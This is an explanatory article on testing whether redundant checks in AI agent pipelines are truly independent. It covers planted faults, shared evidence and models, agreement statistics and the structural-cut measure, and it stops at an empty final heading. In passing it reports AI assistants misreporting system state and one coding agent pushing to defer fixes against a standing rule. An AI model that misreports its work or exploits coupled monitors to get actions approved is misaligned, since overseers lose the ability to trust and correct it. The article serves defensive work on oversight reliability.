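# Testing whether redundant checks in AI agent pipelines are independent by planting faults

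## Redundant checks and the ways they can be coupled

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by reading data, calling tools and acting on the results. An agent pipeline is a chain of such steps, usually with checks between them. A check is any step that can stop or flag an output: a model that reviews another model's work, a vote, a rule engine, a test suite, a comparison of records, or a person. Builders often put several checks in front of an action that is hard to undo, assuming the checks will not all fail at the same time. One way to test that assumption is to plant a fault. The tester puts a known, bounded and reversible error into something the checks may share, and watches which checks react. The method is new for agent systems, and its literature consists of a few measurements, simulations, and proposals that nobody has yet tried systematically.

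Suppose a company runs a database with several read replicas, which are copies that answer queries so that the main server does not have to. A cost-cutting agent sees a monitoring reading of zero queries on one replica and proposes deleting that replica. The reading is false, because the replica is serving three queries. Three checks must all approve the deletion. A reviewer model reads the proposal and its evidence, then approves or rejects it. A rule check, which is an ordinary program, tests whether the replica has no active queries and is less than five seconds behind the main server. A log comparison checks the agent's claims against the replica's recorded activity. The scenario adapts a benchmark task from *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026), where several reviewers vote on such a deletion. The paper specifies the task but reports no results from real language models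 on it.

### What redundancy buys

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of bad proposals. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of bad proposals. Out of 10,000 bad proposals, one check alone lets 500 through and the pair lets 25 through. A third independent check with the same miss rate would let about one through.

A case in which all the checks that should have caught an error miss it is a joint failure. For two checks its probability is

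P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + Cov(M₁, M₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates, M₁ is 1 when the first check misses and 0 when it does not, and M₂ is the same for the other check. The covariance measures how far the misses go together. It is zero for unrelated misses. When both checks miss exactly the same proposals it reaches 0.0475, and the joint failure rate is back at 5%. Neither check has become any worse. The second one simply adds nothing.

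Coupling is a dependence through which one fault can make two or more checks fail together. Partial coupling can be almost as harmful as total coupling. Suppose a stale monitoring feed causes 4% of bad proposals, and both checks miss all of these. Of the other 96%, each check misses about 1%, independently of the other check. Each check then misses about 5% of all bad proposals, and 4.01% get past both, about 16 times the rate expected if the checks were fully independent.

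### Routes of coupling

A shared upstream is anything that two or more checks depend on. In the replica example, the most obvious one is evidence. The reviewer model reads the figure of zero queries, the rule check evaluates the same figure, and the log comparison may use a summary that another program computed from the same feed. He and Yu's task includes two sources that would expose the error, a record of network traffic and the database engine's own transaction status, but reviewers who all receive the monitoring figure never see them. Separate interfaces do not help if they draw on the same source. In an example from He and Yu, two reviewers call different APIs that query the same database. A memory store can also couple checks over time, as when the agent saves a note that the replica is unused and the reviewer retrieves it a week later.

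The agent's reasoning can also influence a reviewer. If the reviewer model works in the same conversation, its input already contains the agent's explanation that the replica is left over from an old migration, which makes the deletion look sensible. People can be influenced in the same way. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on software that AI models write, defend and test, points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

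Rules can also be a shared upstream, since the agent may have loaded the same rule file as the rule check when deciding what to propose. If an edit drops the clause about active queries from that file, the agent starts proposing to delete busy replicas and the rule check passes those proposals. Only an unedited copy of the rule would reveal the change.

Comparing an agent's proposal with a log is not an independent check if the agent wrote the log. If the agent records that it found no client connections and the check compares its proposal with that entry, the two will match whether or not the entry is true. *You can't be your own second view*, Mike Czerwinski's notes on daily work with an AI assistant, gives a real instance. The assistant had written in a thread that a configuration was waiting for a decision. Later that week it relied on the thread and suggested a fix that had already been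 made four days earlier, as a backup file in the directory showed. Another thread listed a related configuration as armed when it had silently failed to take effect for eight days. The remedy is an anchor record, a reference record that the process under check cannot write to. In the replica example, the database engine's transaction status would serve, provided the agent cannot alter it.

Coupling through a shared specification is harder to see, because every check can work correctly and still approve the wrong thing. Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026), in *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, report a case from their company, which builds and maintains software for small service firms. One agent wrote the code for in-app payments and another wrote the tests, both from the same written contract. The agents had separate job queues and no common conversation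 history, and the testing agent never saw the code. The code passed after two cycles, but final invoices did not deduct deposits that customers had paid outside Stripe, the payment processor, and discounts did not carry through correctly to the final charge. The contract lacked the business logic for these cases, so the code and tests lacked it too. One case cannot establish a failure rate, but this one isolates the effect of a shared specification well because the company had already removed most other forms of coupling. Similarly, in the replica example, if the written policy omits standby copies, all three checks will approve the deletion of an idle replica that the company keeps for emergencies.

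The last route is a shared model. A second session of the agent's own model may have clean context and accurate evidence and still draw the same wrong inference, for example that a reading of zero means an idle replica rather than a broken sensor. A developer recounts something similar in O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept offering to defer fixes to a later release despite a standing rule against deferral, and a separate Claude Code session with its own fresh memory produced the same sets of options. Ghanem suggests that, in the security case, a model tends not to flag the flaws it tends to write because it assigns them a low probability of being wrong. In the replica example, a shared model couples the agent to the reviewer model, but it doesn't affect the rule check or the log comparison unless the same model wrote those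 programs.

### Structural and statistical independence

Checks are structurally independent when they run in separate sessions, under separate accounts or in separate organisations. They are statistically independent when their failures coincide no more often than chance would produce. The payments case shows that structurally independent checks can still be statistically dependent. Conversely, a common source can expose two checks to the same fault without making both fail. Two reviewers may both receive the false reading, and one may still reject the deletion because something else in the proposal looks wrong.

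He and Yu require more than separate accounts. They count two reviewers as structurally separate only if no upstream fault in the model of the system can reach both. From this they compute the structural cut (κ_E), the smallest number of such faults that together reach enough reviewers to authorise an action. They also split the covariance between two checks' failures into a part that remains once the state of the shared cause is known and a part that arises because the shared cause moves both failure rates at once. In the stale-feed example above, the part that remains is zero because the two checks err independently given the state of the feed, so the feed accounts for all the excess joint failures.

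Even the stricter notion is not a claim about failure rates. In a follow-up, *Cognitive Admission Control*, He and Yu (2026) describe the protection that a high cut offers as structural and "not a statement of statistical independence". The protection depends on a complete map of what can reach what. They add that the number of pieces of evidence is not the number of independent sources. Ten authentic readings from one faulty sensor still come from one source.

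The number of separate agents may also matter less than what each of them looks at. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026) ranks two setups equally: an agent that checks its own work in a new form, such as a screenshot of the page its code produces, and a separate verifier that only rereads the text. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the routes above, because a screenshot provides new evidence and rereading the same text doesn't, whichever agent does it.

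Engineers who verify critical software have long relied on structural independence, which an annex to the 2004 edition of the standard IEEE 1012 divides into technical, managerial and financial independence (IEEE, 2005). Technical independence means the verifiers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test and analysis tools. Managerial independence puts the verifiers in a separate organisation that chooses what to examine and reports without the developers' prior approval. Financial independence places the verifiers' budget beyond the developers' control, so the developers cannot stop an inquiry by withdrawing its funding. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on Space Shuttle software, gives the US Navy's Trident submarine programme as an example of all three, where one naval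 laboratory developed the software and a separate one verified it. The standard remains active, and IEEE (2025) is a newer edition.

Ghanem argues that when organisations use language models, independence on these axes no longer indicates that they have different blind spots. Two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially independent and still license the same model, fine-tune from the same base, or train on the same public code, so they meet the standard but share blind spots. This objection seems right for the managerial and financial axes, since neither affects what a model learned in training. It applies less to the technical axis than Ghanem allows. The 2004 annex requires verifiers who share a tool with the developers to first test it for errors that could mask errors in the software, and a shared language model can be read as such a tool. On that reading, two teams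 that use the same untested model do not meet the technical condition. But the annex also exempts off-the-shelf tools with an extensive history of use, and a company could plausibly claim the exemption for a popular model.

Whichever reading is right, Ghanem's positive proposal stands. Independence is a property of a pair of agents and has to be measured on the pair, since the same reviewer may be independent of one builder and closely coupled to another. Ghanem defines a coincident-failure ratio, ρ, which comes to the reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A reviewer that misses 20% of the builder's flaws but only 5% of those testers have seeded separately has a ρ of 4, where independence would give 1. The idea comes from work on N-version programming, which found that separately written programs fail on the same inputs more often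 than chance would predict. Ghanem reports no new experiment and hypothesizes that a builder, a defender and a tester from one model family will fail together.

### Planting a fault

A ratio like ρ measures the size of a coupling but doesn't identify the shared upstream source responsible. A planted fault tests one suspected route at a time. The tester picks something that two checks may share, puts a known error into it in a sandbox or staging copy, and runs a case whose right answer is known. Mike Czerwinski described this test for agent systems in a June 2026 blog post, *A quorum costume*, named after a correspondent's description of an untested independence assumption as a "single point of failure wearing a quorum costume". For the replica, the tester would set the query count in the monitoring feed to zero while three queries are running, and leave the database engine's own status unchanged.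 If the log comparison catches the error, it had access to information that the fault did not reach. If all three checks approve, even though the log comparison would normally catch a false count, they relied on the same source.

Czerwinski took the approach from distributed systems, where engineers cut network links to see whether a database still meets its guarantees and shut down live servers to see whether the backup takes over. The post works through three proposed tests, for memory, rules and records, and gives a checklist for running them. It reports no systematic experiment, so it has no counts of how often a check detected a planted fault and no comparison between kinds of check.

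A small incident the day before prompted it, during work on the notes about the AI assistant. The notes described four failures by the assistant, but an early draft told them in Czerwinski's voice, as if they were his own. A reviewing session of the same model read the draft twice and rated it higher each time. A statement at the end of the post then gave the wrong number of review rounds. Czerwinski counts these as three misses of one problem, and he caught them only because he had access to the original session, which the reviewers lacked.

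He concludes that two sessions of one model amount to the same view repeated. The incident is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because the reviewers shared a model with the writer and also lacked the original transcript, the one document that would have exposed the error. Without it, a different model or a human editor might have passed the draft just as easily. Giving the reviewing session the transcript and changing nothing else would have helped show whether the shared model or the missing transcript was responsible.

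## Why agreement between checks does not show independence

The agreement rate between two checks is the share of cases on which they give the same verdict, whether right or wrong. It can't settle whether the checks are independent, but it is a natural measure to look at because a team can compute it from ordinary logs without knowing any correct answers. Planting faults takes more effort and requires a safe place to do it.

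### One agreement rate, many joint error rates

Take two checks that each answer yes or no, and suppose each gives the wrong verdict in a share e of cases. An error here may be a bad proposal approved or a good one rejected. Let j be the share of cases in which both are wrong. Both are then right in 1 − 2e + j of cases, because subtracting e once for each check removes the joint errors twice and one of these has to go back in. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong checks must have given the same one. The checks therefore agree when both are right and when both are wrong:

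agreement = (1 − 2e + j) + j = 1 − 2e + 2j.

More individual errors lower the agreement rate and more joint errors raise it, so the two effects can cancel out. In the table below, the checks in pair A err independently. The checks in pair B are coupled, since their joint error rate would be about 2% if they erred independently.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each check (e) | 10% | 14% |
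| Both wrong (j) | 1% | 5% |
| Both right | 81% | 77% |
| Agreement | 82% | 82% |

Joint errors are five times as common in pair B, even though the agreement rate is the same. Any pair that agrees on 82% of cases satisfies j = e − 0.09. If we also know only that each check is right more than half the time, the joint error rate j could be anything from zero to almost 41%.

Adding more checks does not make agreement rates sufficient to determine error rates. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive the identity for any number of classifiers with any error rates. N classifiers give one agreement rate for every group of two or more, which makes 2^N − N − 1 equations. The unknowns are the error rates of every group and every single classifier, or 2^N − 1, so there are always N fewer equations than unknowns. Three classifiers are enough if one assumes that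 they err independently and beat chance. Under those assumptions, three checks that agree pairwise on 82% of cases have an estimated error rate of 10% each. But three checks with pair B's rates would get the same estimate, because the formula uses only the pairwise agreement rates, and the estimate would miss four-fifths of each pair's joint errors.

When Platanios and colleagues drop the independence assumption, there are infinitely many solutions, and they choose the one whose errors are least dependent. This gave estimates within a few percent of the truth on two real data sets, so it is a reasonable way to estimate accuracy. It would be circular as a test of independence, because the method already favors solutions with less dependent errors.

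A low agreement rate isn't a sign of independence either, since one poor check is enough to produce it. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model translated the eligibility criteria of clinical trials into a formal condition in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Another model wrote a program from its own reading of the same text, and the verifier compared the two. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the program and the weaker GPT-4.1-nano wrote the condition, they agreed on 53.0% of the documents that allowed a comparison. With the roles swapped, they agreed on 14.3%, mostly because one model had captured criteria that the other had missed. The swap changed neither the models nor the separation between them.

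The same work shows how a shared input can produce agreement. In an early version, Maji gave both models the same ready-made list of facts from each document, so the agents "were never in a position to disagree", and verification passed at the first attempt in 50 of 52 documents. In a later version, GPT-4.1-mini filled both roles but read the text separately for each, and it agreed with itself on only 59.3% of documents. The two roles also had different reading instructions this time, so the comparison is not clean, but the near-perfect early score was clearly no evidence that two separate readings had agreed.

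Checks can also agree perfectly when the answer is badly wrong. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a pipeline that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. It computed every published count twice, once in Python from the source files and once by querying a graph database, and would not finish if the results differed. All seven pairs of counts matched, but three of the counts were wrong. The worst was 932, while the best later figure is 220. Both computations had imported the same definitions of one catalogue's status codes, and those definitions misread the codes. A separate validation step returned 3,564 results, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts. That total was bound to match because the step selected the same entries from the same graph, so it gave no independent confirmation. Nobody planted this fault, and a single incident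 is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

### Labelled cases and rare faults

If testers know the right answer to each case, they can count e and j directly, which removes the ambiguity in the identity. This works for frequent errors but doesn't work well for rare shared faults, and serious faults in a working system are usually rare.

Suppose two checks read a shared record that is wrong in 1 case in 1,000, and both fail whenever it is wrong. In all other cases, each errs independently 5% of the time. If the record were never wrong, the checks would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.50% of cases. With the shared fault, they agree on 0.999 × 90.50% + 0.001 × 100% = 90.51%, a difference too small to notice.

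Labelling the cases barely helps, because a sample of 500 has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 61% chance of containing no case with a wrong record, and the team would then learn nothing about such records even from perfect labels. For a 95% chance of at least one such case, the team would have to label about 3,000. That sample would also contain seven or eight ordinary joint errors, and the team could not tell from the verdicts alone which joint error the wrong record caused. The overall correlation between the two checks' errors is about 0.02, and reliably distinguishing that from zero takes roughly 20,000 labelled cases.

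A coupling this hard to find can still matter, because the number of joint errors it causes depends on how reliable the record is. Over 10,000 cases, chance alone produces about 25 joint errors and the record adds 10, which may be tolerable. But if a botched migration makes the record wrong in 1 case in 20, joint errors rise to more than 500, although neither check has changed.

Planting the fault shows within a few trials whether both checks depend on the record. If neither does, and the planted cases are no harder than ordinary ones, both would fail in a given trial with probability 0.25%, and in three trials in a row with probability 1 in 64 million. If both depend on the record, they fail every time.

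### Observing and intervening

Observation can estimate how often the checks fail together under whatever conditions happened to occur, while an intervention creates a chosen condition and tests what the checks do under it. In the rare-record example, both checks always fail when the record is wrong, but the record is right in 999 of 1,000 cases, so joint failures are rare in the observed data.

It is also hard to tell from observation why two checks fail on the same cases. They may read the same record or run on the same model, or some cases may be hard for any check. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes this last possibility in discussing its own model of shared components, since reviewers who share nothing still miss the same hard inputs. Planting a fault changes one input while keeping the case and the checks the same. If the outcome changes consistently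 over repeated runs, that input is responsible. A planted fault does not show how often the fault occurs naturally, which a team still has to learn from its logs and incident history.

In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) took 60 questions about company filings and replaced the key figure in the passage that answered each one with a plausible wrong value, for example by multiplying it by 1.18. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered each question five times. On average, 55% of the answers to a question gave the most common figure when the passage was true, and 59% did when it was altered. The most common figure was correct for 50% of the questions with the true passages and for none with the altered ones, so someone monitoring only agreement would have seen a slight improvement when accuracy had fallen to zero.

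Rajpurohit and colleagues also compared two checks on the answers to the altered passages, all of them wrong by the majority figure. A check against the passage the model had read flagged 35%, and a check against the original passage flagged 77%. The 77% is an upper bound, because the experiment supplied the correct source, which a deployed system would first have to find. The model was also weak, getting half the answers wrong even with clean evidence, and five samples from one model are a poorer form of redundancy than separately built checks. Still, the experiment ran the same questions with and without the fault, so neither hard questions nor the shared model can explain the fall in accuracy.

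### Effective votes

Researchers can use labelled data to measure how much redundancy a panel offers against ordinary errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Kohli used 1,000 items from a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each item, and counted a judge as wrong when its answer differed from the majority label. Each of the nine judges was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the items.

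Kohli computed the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 when two judges err on exactly the same items. The mean over the 36 pairs was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling, where people in one neighbourhood tend to answer alike, turns this into a number of votes. If n votes have equal variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

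m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For nine judges this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise the number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. (Multiplying their nine error rates gives 0.04 items in 1,000.) The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. On the other 22 of the 51 items, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels. The simple identity no longer holds with three possible labels, because checks can disagree with each other even when all of them are wrong.

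Hard items could produce some of this correlation without any coupling between the judges. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which the human labellers had disagreed to a similar degree, and the mean correlation fell to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of it. Difficulty peculiar to language models could explain more, but that would not help a team that relies on such a panel. The majority label on ambiguous items may also be only a preference, but the effective number was still just 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, where the dataset specifies the right answer.

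The second panel study, Amazon's *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), paired each of seven model families with three prompts to make 21 judges. The judges assessed whether product descriptions supported stated attributes such as colour. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

Yet this panel beat every one of its members, and when an expert audited 100 of its unanimous labels, none needed changing. The task was more factual than Kohli's, and the audit covered only labels that also matched the one the data generator had intended, which made them more likely to be correct. Finding no errors in 100 labels is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Even so, the two panels' unanimous verdicts differed widely in reliability, although the panels had similar numbers of effective votes.

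An effective number of votes therefore does not measure the joint failure rate. Two independent judges with the average error rate in Kohli's panel would both err on about 105 items in 1,000, whereas the nine real judges all erred on 51. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives the general reason, which is that pairwise correlation sets an upper limit on the probability of a joint miss but does not determine it. A strongly correlated pair of checks can have fewer joint errors than an uncorrelated pair if its checks are accurate enough.

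### Agreement as a smoke test

A lack of disagreement between two checks can still suggest that they are not independent, but only if their error rates are roughly known. If each errs independently on 5% of cases, they should disagree on 9.5%, and the probability of no disagreement in 100 cases is about 1 in 20,000. If each errs on only 1%, that probability is 14%, so 100 cases without a disagreement are little evidence against independence.

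When two checks contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and this can be known even without labels. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds alarms on this logic in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. But *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges that such reasoning can never show that checks which agree are wrong.

Error correlation on labelled cases is much better evidence of whether checks are independent than raw agreement. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on fact checking, mathematics, code review and truthfulness. They estimated error rates and correlations on half the items, then predicted the loss from various committees' mistakes on the other half. Predictions that included the correlations accounted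 for 96.7% of the variation in loss, against 84.0% for predictions that assumed independence. Measured correlation is therefore a good guide to how a committee will perform when the errors are of a familiar kind.

However, the two halves came from the same benchmarks, so this success is weak evidence about faults that neither half contained. The correlation can also differ between good and bad cases. A team worried about wrongly approved deletions should measure it on proposals that deserve rejection, but a working pipeline may supply few of those. Li and Hai also could not estimate the correlation for judges that approved or rejected nearly everything, and a reviewer that sees mostly sound proposals may well approve nearly all of them.

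Unanimous verdicts can be wrong more often than split ones. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) modelled nine voters who normally err 20% of the time and suffer a shared failure in 10% of cases. If the shared failure raises each voter's error rate to 90%, unanimous verdicts are wrong 24.28% of the time, compared with 11.75% for majority verdicts overall. If it raises the rate only to 80%, unanimous verdicts are wrong 10.00% of the time, compared with 11.57% overall. These figures are calculated from assumed probabilities, not measured on real agents, but they support the advice in Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* to treat unanimity in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign. Without labels, a team cannot tell from its vote counts which of the two modelled situations it is in.

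Czerwinski accepts the disagreement rate only as a smoke test. Two checks can differ in wording, tone and confidence and still rely on the same false information from the same source. In the replica example, one reviewer might approve the deletion while another approves it with low confidence and asks for a backup first. On other days they might reach opposite verdicts because one gives more weight to missing paperwork. Their record would show a healthy amount of disagreement, but both would still be wrong whenever the monitoring feed was wrong.

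Czerwinski argues this without data, but the filings experiment includes a similar case. When Rajpurohit and colleagues repeated their test on 40 questions with DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, the five answers to each altered passage agreed about as little as five answers can. The most common answer was right 3% of the time, down from 35% with the true passage. Much of the disagreement came from noise in extracting the figures, and it did not protect against the false number.

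A team could learn more from its logs by comparing the deciding fact in each case instead of the final verdict. For instance, it could record which query count each reviewer relied on and where that count came from. If the counts matched, the reviewers could still have used either one source or two. Planting a false count could show which, but a tester first has to know what the checks have in common.

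## Mapping what the checks share

A tester who wants to plant a fault in a shared upstream needs a map of what each check depends on. Engineers of large distributed systems needed similar maps before agent pipelines existed, because copies of a service that look separate often share a network switch, a power supply or a software library. Two of their methods also apply to checks, and He and Yu's structural cut uses similar reasoning for votes by AI reviewers.

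### Risk groups in a fault graph

*Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014) proposed auditing redundant systems for shared dependencies before anything fails. The audit looks for risk groups, which are sets of components whose simultaneous failure would take the whole service down. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) gives the example of a service that keeps its data on three servers in three racks. If all the racks connect through one switch, that switch is a risk group on its own, although the operator expects an outage only if all three servers fail together.

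The audit starts by collecting dependency data. Programs on each server record its network routes, hardware and software packages. The auditor turns these records into a fault graph, a diagram with failure of the whole service at the top and failures of single components at the bottom. Gates connect the levels. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs fails, and an AND gate does so only if all of them fail, so redundancy appears as an AND gate.

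Take a service that runs on two systems and fails only if both do. System E1 needs components A1 and A2, and system E2 needs A2 and A3. The algorithm works from the bottom up:

1. Each component starts with one risk group that contains only itself.
2. An OR gate collects the groups of its inputs. E1 therefore has the groups {A1} and {A2}, and E2 has {A2} and {A3}.
3. An AND gate joins every group from one input with every group from the other. This gives {A1, A2}, {A1, A3}, {A2} and {A2, A3}.
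4. The algorithm discards any group that contains a smaller one. The minimal risk groups {A2} and {A1, A3} remain.

The operator paid for two systems, but A2 alone can stop both. If failure probabilities are available, the auditor can also rank the groups. Suppose A1, A2 and A3 fail independently with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%. The service then fails with probability 0.2 + 0.03 − 0.006 = 22.4%. A2 has failed in 89% of those outages, and A1 and A3 have both failed in 13%. (The shares overlap because all three can fail at once.)

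The exact algorithm is too slow for large systems, so Zhai also describes a sampling method. It randomly marks each component as failed or working, checks whether the service would survive, and records the failed components if it would not. On a generated network of 27,648 servers and 2,880 switches and routers, the prototype found about 90% of the relevant dependencies within three hours. A pipeline with three or five checks is usually small enough for the exact method.

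### Working backwards from a correct outcome

Lineage-driven fault injection starts from a successful run and looks for faults that could have prevented its result. The lineage of a result is the record of the data and messages that produced it. Alvaro (2015) describes the method and a prototype called Molly in *Data-centric Programming for Distributed Systems*.

The smallest worked example comes from Alvaro and Andrus, in *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, the slides of a talk on using the method at Netflix. A client writes a record to a storage system, and the record is safe because replicas A and B both hold it. Each replica could have received it from either of two broadcasts, 1 and 2. That makes four routes to a safe record, and breaking a route takes the failure of its replica or its broadcast. The record is lost only if every route breaks:

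(A or 1) and (A or 2) and (B or 1) and (B or 2),

where each symbol stands for the failure of that replica or broadcast. A solver, a program that finds ways to make such a formula true, returns two smallest solutions, {A, B} and {1, 2}. Losing replica A and broadcast 1 would not be enough, because broadcast 2 still reaches B.

The tool then injects one of these combinations and runs the system again. If the record is lost, the tool has found a bug. If the record survives, the new run must contain a route that the formula lacked, so the tool adds that route and solves again. In Alvaro's example, node A sends a message to B and C and repeats it until they acknowledge it. In a run without faults, B can get the message directly from A or through C. When Molly blocked both paths, the missing acknowledgement made A send the message again. A fault-free run never triggers this retry, so its trace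 could not have included it.

Some bugs appear only when several faults occur together. Molly reproduced one that an engineer had first found by hand in Kafka, a widely used message queue. A network fault cuts two of three replicas off from the third, which is the leader, and from the service that lists which replicas are up to date. The leader, now the only replica on the list, accepts a write, acknowledges it and crashes, and the write is lost. Each part behaves as designed, and neither fault alone would lose the write.

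Molly found critical bugs in 7 of the 14 systems that Alvaro tested. Alvaro and Andrus report that an adapted version at Netflix found 11 critical bugs in 200 experiments on a function that involves about 100 services. Testing every combination of failures was impossible, since there are 16 billion ways for seven of 100 services to fail.

For a set of checks, the result that went well is a correct rejection. Suppose the monitoring feed truthfully reports three active queries on the replica and all three checks reject the deletion. The reviewer model rejects it because of the feed. The rule check rejects it because of the feed and the clause about active queries in the rule file. The log comparison rejects it because of the activity log. Since one rejection is enough to stop the deletion, a fault must undo all three:

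feed and (feed or rule file) and log.

The smallest solution is a false feed and a false log. If the log comparison uses a summary computed from the feed, the last term becomes "feed or log", and a false feed alone is enough.

Mapping what the checks share can use Molly's search but needs different faults. Molly simulates crashes, lost messages and broken connections, but not components that send wrong data. A well-built check would probably stop if a query count were missing, but it can approve if the count is falsely reported as zero.

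### The structural cut

He and Yu built their model for votes. It draws on their earlier paper, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), about reviewers who follow the voting protocol and still approve something wrong. The structural cut, κ_E, has three ingredients.

The fault basis is the finite list of upstream faults that the analysis considers, for example "the monitoring feed is stale". Each entry needs a defined way to occur and to spread, and no cause may appear twice under different names. If two entries have a common ancestor within the stated boundary of the analysis, that ancestor must also be on the list. Next, He and Yu add one local fault for each reviewer, which represents that reviewer's own mistake and affects no other reviewer. These local faults guarantee that some set of faults reaches enough reviewers, so κ_E always has a value.

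The exposure map D assigns to each fault c the set D(c) of reviewers that c can reach through any chain of sources, tools and intermediate results.

A minimal decisive coalition is a group of reviewers whose approvals are enough to authorise the action, but would not be if any member were removed. If three of five reviewers must approve, any three of them form such a coalition. If the vote must be unanimous, the only such coalition is the whole panel.

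κ_E is the smallest number of faults whose combined reach includes a whole minimal decisive coalition:

κ_E = min { |C| : W ⊆ ⋃_{c ∈ C} D(c) for some minimal decisive coalition W },

where C is a set of faults from the basis and |C| is the number of faults in it.

Suppose five reviewers vote and three must approve. Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 receive the same telemetry feed (a stream of measurements from the running system), while reviewers 4 and 5 have their own sources. Then D(feed) = {1, 2, 3}. Those three reviewers can authorise the action by themselves, so κ_E = 1 despite the five votes.

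κ_E depends on the chosen basis. In the earlier example, two reviewers query one database through separate interfaces. If both must approve and the basis lists only interface faults, each fault reaches one reviewer and κ_E = 2. Once someone discovers the shared database and adds it to the basis, κ_E falls to 1, although the system has not changed. The earlier figure was correct for interface faults but did not cover the data behind the interfaces.

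He and Yu prove three results from the definition. A quorum of any size can have κ_E = 1, because one source may reach every member, and then a single fault covers every coalition.

Adding voters without changing the threshold cannot raise κ_E if the existing dependencies stay the same. Suppose an action needs three approvals from five reviewers. After two more join, any three of the original five can still authorise it, so a fault that affects three of them is still enough. New voters can also lower κ_E. Two reviewers with separate sources have κ_E = 2 when both must approve. If a third joins who reads the same source as the first, and two approvals are still enough, that source alone can affect both, so κ_E falls to 1.

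Finding more shared ancestry can only lower κ_E or leave it unchanged. Every set of faults that covered a coalition on the old map still covers it on the updated map, and the newly found ancestry may allow a smaller set to cover it.

The table applies the definition to variants of the vote with the telemetry feed. Every reviewer outside the feed's reach has a separate source.

| Arrangement | Approvals needed | κ_E |
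|---|---|---|
| Feed reaches three of five reviewers | 3 | 1 |
| Two more reviewers join | 3 | 1 |
| One of the three exposed reviewers gets a separate source | 3 | 2 |
| Threshold rises, sources unchanged | 4 | 2 |
| All five reviewers have separate sources | 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

Giving voters separate sources or raising the approval threshold helps where adding voters does not. With a higher threshold, however, it takes fewer mistaken rejections to block a sound action.

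Computing κ_E exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every large case. It can be worked out by hand for small panels and estimated roughly for larger ones. If m approvals are needed and no single fault reaches more than r reviewers, κ_E lies between m/r, rounded up, and m.

### From exposure to unsafe approval

κ_E counts the faults that could reach enough reviewers. The number that matters for safety is how many faults it takes to get an unsafe action approved, which He and Yu call κ_S. They prove that κ_E ≤ κ_S under three assumptions.

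- **Authorisation alignment:** approving an unsafe action always counts as an error by the reviewer. This fails if the written policy itself is wrong, as with the policy that omits standby copies.
- **Closed causal accounting:** every mistaken approval traces back to at least one fault in the basis that has actually occurred.
- **Complete conservative exposure:** the map includes every real path from a fault to a reviewer. It may include extra paths but must not omit any.

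The proof follows from the three assumptions. If an unsafe action passes, the reviewers who approved it include a minimal decisive coalition. They all erred (first assumption), each error traces to a fault that occurred (second), and the map contains the path from that fault to the reviewer (third). These faults cover the coalition, so there are at least κ_E of them.

The second assumption is harder to justify when reviewers share a model. Suppose three reviewers with separate evidence run on one model and all draw the same wrong inference. If the basis has no entry for the model, an analyst can record three local faults. The inequality still holds, but the analyst has counted one cause as three faults. He and Yu acknowledge that such reviewers have κ_E = 2 under a two-of-three rule only because the basis leaves out faults in the model. Adding such a fault would lower κ_E to 1.

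Even when all the assumptions hold, κ_E is a count and does not measure probability. For example, one panel might rely on a single source that is wrong in 1 case in 10,000, while another requires approval from two reviewers with separate sources, each independently wrong in 1 case in 20. If reviewers err exactly when their source is wrong, the first panel approves a bad action in 0.01% of cases and the second in 0.25%. The second panel has the higher κ_E but 25 times the failure rate. He and Yu's appendix gives an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe approval under the same assumptions. The limit is the sum, over all minimal sets of faults that cover a coalition, of the probability that every fault in the set occurs together. Calculating it requires fault rates that many teams will not have.

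### What a map leaves out

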